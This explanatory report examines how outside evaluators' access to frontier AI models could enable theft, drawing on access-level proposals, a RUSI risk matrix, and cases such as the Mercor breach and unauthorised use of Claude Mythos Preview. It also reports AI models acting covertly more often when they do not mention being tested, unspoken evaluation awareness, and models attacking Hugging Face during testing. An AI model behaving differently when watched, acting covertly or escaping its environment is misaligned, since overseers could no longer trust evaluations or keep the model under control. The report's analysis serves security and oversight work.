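# Outside evaluators of frontier AI models and the risk of model theft

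## What do outside evaluators get access to, and what counts as stealing a model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Customers usually send text to a model over the internet and get text back, while the model itself stays on servers that the developer controls. Outside organisations test many of these models, often before release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the model. To test well, they ask for more access than customers get. Each extra form of access also creates another opportunity for theft, whether by an outside thief or a dishonest tester.

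The most valuable thing to take is the model's weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a weight in nearly those words. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model, given enough of the right chips, without the safeguards that the developer operates separately. These safeguards include programs called classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, and staff and software that watch for suspicious accounts. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but someone who has the weights can remove it with further training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy or cut off its user the way it can close a customer's account.

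### Who the evaluators are

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model or the developer's safeguards. Governments run some of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its testing team in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with it. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from November, described a "tiny" division that had no permanent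 leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Other evaluators include companies, such as Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. There are also nonprofits, such as METR, known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave. Some academics are evaluators too, such as Stephen Casper at MIT, who works on how outsiders can audit closed models.

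In most cases the developer decides which outside evaluators get access, and it can refuse because of worries about theft or for any other reason. The US government's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published it. That month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

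### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels combine what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

At AL1 the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs but can't see its internals. Testers call this black-box access. It still includes much more than a customer gets, such as versions of the model saved at different points in training and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can also read the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer, and can switch the classifiers off. This access helps to show what the model can do without its safeguards. But no one can try more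 than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the reliability of a reassuring result depends on how good the evaluator's prompts were.

AL2 adds partial, or grey-box, access to the internals. The evaluator sees log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word or fragment of a word. The evaluator can often use these to estimate how frequently a rare behaviour occurs with far fewer queries than counting would take. For a behaviour that turns up once in ten thousand answers, counting takes tens of thousands of queries. The evaluator can also change how the model picks its words, see how the safety classifiers respond, and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the evaluator chooses, and it can bring out abilities that no prompt uncovered.

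AL3 is full, or white-box, access. The evaluator can read and alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. It can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output. It can fine-tune the model towards any objective and analyse the safety classifiers separately from the model. In principle, full access extends to the weights, but an evaluator can use them without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues do not list a file of weights to take away under AL3, and they point out that a developer can reduce the risk of theft by offering access on its premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

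The levels also differ in what the developer tells the evaluator. Each row below adds to the one before.

| Level | What the developer discloses | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Topics left out of the training data, and hazardous ones left in; the model's standing instructions and tools; brief statements about internal test results; the safeguards in place, their design and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
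| AL2 | Non-public settings for tools and for running the model; a detailed description of the internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | A detailed breakdown of the training data and how the developer curated it; the design of the software that lets the model act as an agent; full internal test reports; the thresholds at which filters trigger; rules on which employees can reach what | More than 20 business days |

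### What evaluators receive in practice

Most evaluators work at around AL1, often with less time than that level calls for. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues cite precedents for parts of AL2, in which developers let outsiders fine-tune a model or see log-probabilities. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so they could have missed a private arrangement.

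OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest account of evaluators' access from a developer. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models and information that it intends to make public, and it gives them more when a test needs it. For GPT-5, it supplied early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Organisations testing for cyber and biological risks worked with the safeguards both on and off, and several others read the chain of thought directly. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may similarly give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards under its agreements.

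OpenAI's description does not mention model weights. The AI Security Institute did not ask for them either in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name. It asked for a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tuning through an interface, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff.

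Some outsiders learn a lot about how a developer works without testing a model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead. Over several weeks, it showed them test records and details of the fine-tuning. Embedded assessments go further, giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

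### Why evaluators want more

The main argument for deeper access is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness. When a model behaves well because it suspects a test, testers learn little about how it will behave afterwards.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box tester cannot edit the model's reasoning, so they would have found only the 13.2% rate.

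Evaluators can't rule out evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought either, because a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

Apollo Research has a stake in how much access evaluators get, since it tests models for developers. Also, Anthropic's own staff did the work on Mythos Preview, so that work shows that the tools are useful but not whether outsiders need them. Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer relied on for its internal tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The proposed minimum is raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. Apollo Research also proposes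 that evaluators be able to use any method the developer has for reducing a model's sense that it is being tested.

These requests go well past AL1, but none requires a copy of the weights on the evaluator's computers. Apollo Research suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work and leaves the engineering to others. Judging whether such environments are good enough is harder than the proposal suggests.

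### Which rules call for outside evaluation

European Union law now gives some support to the push for access. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

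The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier model already accepted as safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early on and failed to appoint any. Evaluators must receive "adequate access", which can include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. The developer must weigh the security risks of this access and guard against them, and an evaluator without proper information security does not count as qualified.

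The Code's wording leaves open how much access is adequate. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as the state of the art, and they think developers can provide AL2 today without significant security risk. The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

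Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and does not have to test a model. The audit still requires access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, some of them confidential. The developer may insist that auditors read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking. The law will therefore give a new group of outsiders access to many of a developer's documents, but perhaps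 not to its models.

### Three ways to lose a model

People use "stealing a model" to mean at least three different losses, and what a thief could get through evaluators' access depends on which one they mean.

Copying the weights is the plainest. The thief ends up with the same model, at full strength, without paying for its training.

In distillation, a thief sends a model a large number of prompts, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The imitation may come close to the original on the kinds of question the thief asked and fall well short elsewhere. Distillation requires only the ability to query the model, so a paying customer can attempt it too. But an evaluator's access can include raw chains of thought, log-probabilities and answers from a helpful-only model, all of which hold information that ordinary customers may never see.

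In capability reconstruction, the thief builds a similar model without copying anything from the original, using knowledge of how the developer made it, such as the mix of training data, the filtering, the design and the experiments that failed. The thief still has to pay for a training run, so this knowledge is most useful to a rival developer or a state with plenty of chips. It can also leak unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could carry it from one to another. Software that monitors for large outgoing files will not detect knowledge that leaves in a person's memory.

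Evaluators hold other secrets that would do harm if leaked, such as methods that get past a model's safeguards. Such a leak would help people misuse the developer's model but would not give them a model of their own.

Security rules focus on the weights. The EU Code's detailed security measures are largely about protecting a model's unreleased weights, and the Illinois law requires developers to describe how they secure theirs. The best-known scale of protection, the security levels SL1 to SL5 from the research organisation RAND, also grades defences against weight theft. A developer could meet a high standard on all of these and still lose much of a model's value through its outputs or through what outsiders learn about its training.

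## How could each kind of access lead to theft?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes closest to mapping how an evaluator's access could lead to theft. The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, rates how much each of eight kinds of access helps with eight kinds of harm. For theft of the model itself, it gives the top rating to reading the model's internals, and a medium rating each to querying the model, altering it and using the computers it runs on.

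### Who made the ratings

RUSI convened a taskforce that met online for three workshops between October and December 2025. One workshop covered how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, another covered which kinds of access carry which risks, and the last covered how to reduce those risks. Across the workshops and separate consultations, Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts from AI developers, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Taskforce members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

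Google sponsored the project. According to the web page for RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the members included staff from Google and Google DeepMind, and from METR, Irregular, FAR.AI and AVERI, which test or audit models. A developer that wants to limit access has a reason to rate the risks high, while an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to rate them low. Including both gives some protection against either bias. But the published matrix has one agreed label per cell and doesn't show who argued for what or how much they disagreed.

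The ratings cover only closed models, and only evaluators that are companies or independent researchers. Hurel and colleagues left out government regulators and law enforcement. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also appear to be excluded, since they are neither companies nor independent researchers. The matrix is therefore of little use for assessing some of the most important evaluators. Some government access would be hard to rate even on a matrix that covered governments. An executive order from June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before release, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that there is no public account of what that access involves.

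Hurel and colleagues also set aside harm that a model causes by itself and limit their matrix to theft and loss by people. Two months after they published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### The seven risks

Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of security risk:

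- Model theft: someone gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards, through what they type or through instructions hidden in a document that the model reads. The model itself stays the same.
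- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out by mistake, without an attacker.
- Credential compromise: an attacker gets hold of an outsider's login details and uses them.
- Access persistence: an outsider's access stays open after the agreed period, and an attacker makes use of it.

The matrix has an eighth column for weaponisation, which means using the model to do real harm, such as automating a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues treat it as an outcome of the other seven.

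Their single rating for "model theft" covers both stealing the exact model and building an imitation of it, which the previous section treated separately.

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism. Low means it contributes indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings here come from the five columns on losing a model or the knowledge behind it. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues consider not applicable.

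| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Altering internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
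| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and software around the model | – | – | – | – | High |
| Compute infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

### Reading and altering the model's internals

Reading internals is the only kind of access rated high for theft, because someone who can open the weight files may be able to copy them. It is also rated high for accidental exposure, because an evaluator or developer could leave a weight file in badly configured cloud storage.

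The row covers too wide a range of access for one rating. Hurel and colleagues put it at both AL2 and AL3, levels they borrow from Charnock and colleagues, so it runs from seeing a selection of activations to having the weights themselves. The high rating fits an evaluator who can reach the weight files, but it is probably too high for one who works through an interface that keeps those files on the developer's servers. An evaluator who sends a prompt through such an interface and gets back its activations sees some of the model's internals but receives no weight file to steal. Most proposals for deeper access use this kind of interface.

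Hurel and colleagues consider write access, the ability to alter the model, the riskiest kind overall. They rate it high for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and access persistence. An attacker could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training. Unlike a jailbreak, which lasts for one session, the change would stay in the model and affect everyone who used it afterwards.

Write access poses only a medium risk of theft, though. The worry is that someone removes the model's safety training and then takes the altered weights. They would still have to copy the weights, and permission to change a model doesn't necessarily include permission to copy it. When an evaluator fine-tunes a model through a developer's interface, the evaluator sends in training examples and queries the result, while the original and fine-tuned models both stay on the developer's servers.

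So a developer mainly worried about theft could choose the wrong kind of access by following the overall ranking. It might refuse to let an evaluator fine-tune the model through an interface, even though fine-tuning reveals a lot about dangerous abilities, while allowing supposedly safer "read-only" access that puts the weights within reach.

### Querying the model

The medium theft rating for querying reflects the risk of distillation. There is strong evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but the known campaigns used the kind of access that customers have. The RUSI report's example is OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used outputs from OpenAI's models to build competing ones.

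Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies listed the routes to the models, none of which requires an evaluator: the developers' ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that obscure who the user is, a grey market of proxy services, and premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared.

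An evaluator's account could still be more useful to a thief than a customer's account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and targeted "protected reasoning", the chain of thought that OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. The operators got the reasoning out by manipulating their exchanges with the model, not by breaking into a database. Some evaluators can already read such reasoning, so a thief who took over one of their accounts could read it without manipulating the model.

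Heavy use might also look less suspicious coming from an evaluator. The fraudulent accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, according to Anthropic's figures. An evaluator can need tens of thousands of queries to count a rare behaviour, as many as dozens of those accounts sent together. But the whole campaign involved 16 million exchanges, hundreds of times more than that test requires, so a thief who ran it through one evaluator's account would stand out if the developer was watching the volume.

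At AL2 the outputs contain more information. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can analyse log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as its size. They draw on research by Nicholas Carlini and others, who recovered part of a commercial language model this way in 2024. Recovering part of a model falls far short of producing a usable copy, but it could save a rival some guesswork.

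A medium rating therefore seems about right for an account with raw reasoning, log-probabilities and the safeguards off, but too high for plain querying. A company that already queries the model through thousands of customer accounts would lose little if developers stopped giving evaluators the same access.

### Servers, settings and tools

Compute infrastructure means the machines that run the model, and the hardware and networks they depend on. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from access to it as medium because of side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret data from the side effects of processing it, such as how long an operation takes. They cite no research for this rating.

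The rating is hard to reconcile with the rest of the row. Compute infrastructure is the only kind of access with high ratings for both credential compromise and access persistence, because its logins are valuable targets and because a developer finds this access hardest to detect and revoke. The servers also have to hold the weights to run the model, so someone with full administrative control of the servers might not need a side channel. This may matter little for evaluators, since testing a model's behaviour doesn't normally require control of the machines it runs on. Apollo Research's list of minimum access, for example, doesn't include such control.

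The other rows have no theft rating. Configuration covers the model's standing instructions and settings. The "environment and scaffolding" row covers the tools and software around the model, such as the programs it can run and outside systems it can connect to. Evaluation data covers test results and the developer's own analysis of threats. None of these contains the weights, but Hurel and colleagues warn that an attacker can use low-risk access for reconnaissance, learning how a system is laid out before trying to get further in. An attacker could also use test results to find known weaknesses in the safeguards.

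### Knowledge of how the model was made

Training data gets no theft rating either, but it gets the only high rating for capability reconstruction. Hurel and colleagues include training methods and data pipelines in this row and call them "the blueprint". Evaluation results get a medium rating because they show what a model can do and where its developer is heading.

The line between the two columns is less firm than the matrix suggests. In an earlier table, Hurel and colleagues listed model theft among the risks of access to training data, but noted that data alone doesn't make theft possible. The same table didn't list theft as a risk of write access, which later got a medium rating for it. The later version is more sensible about training data, since a training recipe doesn't give anyone the model.

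The RUSI report's main example of reconstruction is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The report mentions only an indictment from 2025. Prosecutors had first charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026, four months before the report came out, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. He later told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

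Ding was an employee, not an evaluator. His case also fits the matrix badly. The documents described Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that ties thousands of chips into one machine. That information belongs in the matrix under compute infrastructure, which has a low rating for capability reconstruction. Either the example is poor or the rating should be higher.

The breach of Mercor in spring 2026 is closer to an evaluator's situation. Mercor is a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). Attackers got in through LiteLLM, software from another supplier. The breach may have exposed how several developers select and label their data, along with parts of their training strategies, according to The Next Web (2026). Mercor supplied data and did not test models, but an evaluator that works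 for several developers is in a similar position, because one break-in could expose all of them.

Deep access also makes it harder to limit what evaluators learn. In an embedded assessment, they may come across sensitive information unrelated to their task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem, citing the RUSI report on what information could help competitors if leaked. A developer can decide which documents to hand over, but it has much less control over what evaluators overhear or see on a colleague's screen.

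### Stolen logins and accounts left open

Credential compromise and access persistence differ from the other risks because they are ways of getting in. Hurel and colleagues call them "cross-cutting". An attacker who uses an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator could do, whether that is querying a helpful-only model or reading its internals. An honest evaluator may never learn that this has happened.

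The attacker might get the login by phishing (tricking someone into giving it away), by breaking into the evaluator's computers, or with an insider's help. They may then try to escalate privileges, using a limited account to gain control of a more powerful one. Even a login that only allows queries could help them reach the weights, but only if the developer hasn't separated its systems well.

The RUSI example shows how one stolen login leads to the next, though it doesn't involve evaluators. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by the company Salesloft. A token is a stored pass that lets one program into another without asking for a password each time. Drift's customers had given it access to their records in Salesforce, a widely used database for sales and customer information. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes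 of these records and, according to Salesloft, searched for passwords and keys to other services.

Access persistence usually begins when a project ends or a researcher changes jobs and nobody closes the account. Fewer people are likely to be watching the account by then, and an attacker who finds it can extract information slowly over a long period. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as high for write access, compute infrastructure and the tools around a model, where an attacker could also install something that preserves their access. The controls they propose include making credentials expire automatically.

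The RUSI text's example of persistence is weak because it involves accidental exposure, not access that outlived its purpose. *Business Insider* found that a contractor working for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. (The RUSI text dates this to July 2024, but the article appeared in July 2025.) There is no evidence that anyone misused the folder.

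The matrix also omits access persistence and credential compromise in places where they should appear. Hurel and colleagues write that both risks amplify threats across every type of access, yet they mark access persistence as not applicable to reading internals. A forgotten account that can still read the weights would be among the worst cases of access persistence. They also mark credential compromise as not applicable to the tools around a model, although that row includes login tokens and their earlier table put credential compromise first among its risks.

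### How much weight the ratings can bear

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Developers publish little about security incidents, so outsiders often can't tell whether a threat has never occurred or has never become public. Participants at a RUSI event in May 2026 had the same difficulty separating existing threats from potential ones, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

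Most of the real-world examples do not come from evaluations, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the cases above, they cite a criminal chatbot built on a freely available model, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware. Only the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model involved outsiders who had received a model from its developer for research. The examples show that people steal AI secrets and abuse logins, but not how often they do so through an evaluator.

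Some of Hurel and colleagues' overall conclusions don't match their individual ratings either. They name querying and evaluation data as the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk. But querying is rated high-risk for safety bypass and evaluation data is rated high-risk for accidental exposure, while configuration has no high ratings.

A bigger limitation is that the labels describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Reading internals would deserve its high rating for theft even if the chance of an evaluator stealing a model were one in a million, because theft would still be much harder without that access. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information, but they don't give a probability either. Estimating one would require other evidence, including how often attackers target evaluators and how well evaluators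 defend themselves.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with matrices of this type and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. One problem is range compression, where very different risks get the same label. In the theft column, for example, "medium" covers both distillation, which companies have carried out through millions of queries, and side-channel attacks on a developer's servers, for which Hurel and colleagues cite no evidence. The labels also can't be added up, so the matrix doesn't show whether an evaluator with three medium-rated kinds of access is a greater risk than one with a single high-rated kind.

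The matrix is more useful as a checklist that a developer can use, before granting access, to see which routes a particular evaluation would open. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats occur and which controls work, and to revise the ratings as evidence comes in.

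## Has a model ever leaked through an outside party?

Model weights have leaked through outside parties at least twice, in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, a group of enthusiasts used the access of a contractor who had done evaluation work to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The group could only query the model, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing weights through an evaluator.

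### Copies that developers handed out

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, or weights. Researchers had to request the weights, and Meta meant to send them only to people it approved. Senator Josh Hawley's office said in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023) that the full model appeared online within days. It turned up on the anonymous forum 4chan and on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as ETCentric reported in *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, and anyone could then download it.

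In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and criticised Meta for distributing the model in an "unrestrained and permissive manner". Hawley's office added that Meta appeared to have done minimal vetting of applicants.

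Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but restated Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Because Meta was about to give away a better model, it had little reason to guard the old one closely. The LLaMA leak is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer and an evaluator would protect weights that both wanted to keep secret.

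It does show the danger of sending out many copies, since a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak the model. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is about 63% with 100 recipients and about 3% with three. A developer that shares weights with a few evaluators is closer to the three-recipient case, and it can check three organisations much more carefully than a hundred.

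A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when someone uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked it. The copy was a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Here too the outsider already had the weights. The outsider was a customer, though, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model fairly openly.

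### The breach at Mercor

The break-in at Mercor, the supplier of training data, began with an attack on a supplier of one of its suppliers. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan software for security holes. The group used that attack to get the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI services from different companies. It then used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), but they collected passwords, access keys and cloud logins from the computers that ran them. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

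The LiteLLM attack more likely happened on March 24 than on March 27, the date The Next Web gave. TechInformed's article *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* cited the security company Datadog as saying that the attack happened on March 24 and that the attackers had moved on to a different package, Telnyx, by March 27.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, reported that the claimed data included 939 gigabytes of source code and that most of the rest was identity documents and recordings of video interviews. In June, Mercor wrote to the experts it had recruited, saying that it had finished its investigation and that the incident affected their personal information (Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach*, 2026).

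The attackers reportedly obtained AI developers' datasets and details of secret projects, but Nolan described these reports as unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor because of this possibility, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. No stolen model weights have been reported, and a company that supplies training data has no obvious need for weights.

Mercor's weakness was LiteLLM, an ordinary piece of software for connecting to models from several developers. Evaluators who test such a range of models need a tool like this, so they could easily have the same weakness. The attackers put malicious code in LiteLLM and collected logins from whoever installed it, so they didn't have to choose Mercor in advance.

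### The Discord group and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so it offered access to about 40 organisations that could use it to secure their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models.

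Bloomberg's source was an anonymous person whose own access the group had used. The extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explain how the group got in:

1. The source already had permission to use Anthropic's models, and software for evaluating them, through contract work.
2. Data from the Mercor breach revealed the format that Anthropic used for the online locations of its models.
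3. The group used that format to guess where Mythos was, and the guess was right.

According to this account, the poisoning of LiteLLM on March 24 helped strangers gain access to a restricted model at a different company exactly two weeks later. The account is also the most specific public evidence that the Mercor breach exposed developers' secrets as well as personal data.

A correct guess about the location shouldn't have been enough. If Anthropic had limited the contractor's permission to the models the work required, the server would have refused the request, but it apparently did not. The source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the permission was too broad in general, not just for Mythos.

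The contractor was an evaluator in a loose sense, having done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg left unnamed for security reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) described the company itself as one that evaluates Anthropic's models. But "evaluating" could mean testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or being paid by the hour to rate which of two answers is better, and none of the reports makes clear which it was. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* described Anthropic's vendors as helping with "model development", which sounds more like rating answers.

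The difference matters because the two kinds of work involve different people and controls. A developer may hire many contractors through a vendor and never deal with most of them directly. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR have fewer testers, who check the developer's product rather than help build it. Both kinds of evaluator could still have the flaw in this case, a login that gave access to more models than it should have.

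The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos began on April 7. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* gives that date, as does the report from The Verge quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026). Bloomberg's account is consistent with it. In *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Jungco (2026) places the access "just days after" the release, but also reports that the group had used the model since launch. Dates around April 21 refer to when the news came out.

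**What did Anthropic find?** Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Anthropic does not seem to have published any later findings, so the explanation of how the group got in still depends on one participant's account, and that person may have had reasons to exaggerate or leave things out. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use Mythos but not of how it gained access.

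No one has reported that the group copied any weights. Its members sent prompts and received answers, like ordinary customers. According to the source, they wanted to play with new models, and they stuck to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They could have used Mythos to attack computer systems, which is why Anthropic had restricted access to it. Stealing the model by distillation would have been harder to hide because it takes so many queries.

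David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*) that thousands of people across the 40 or so partner companies probably had access to Mythos. His point is about customers more than evaluators. CAISI also had access, and the UK institute had tested the model, but no public report connects either with the leak.

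Lindner argued that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A capable intelligence service could probably have done what the Discord group did, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had. The same route would also have let it only query Mythos, not obtain the weights.

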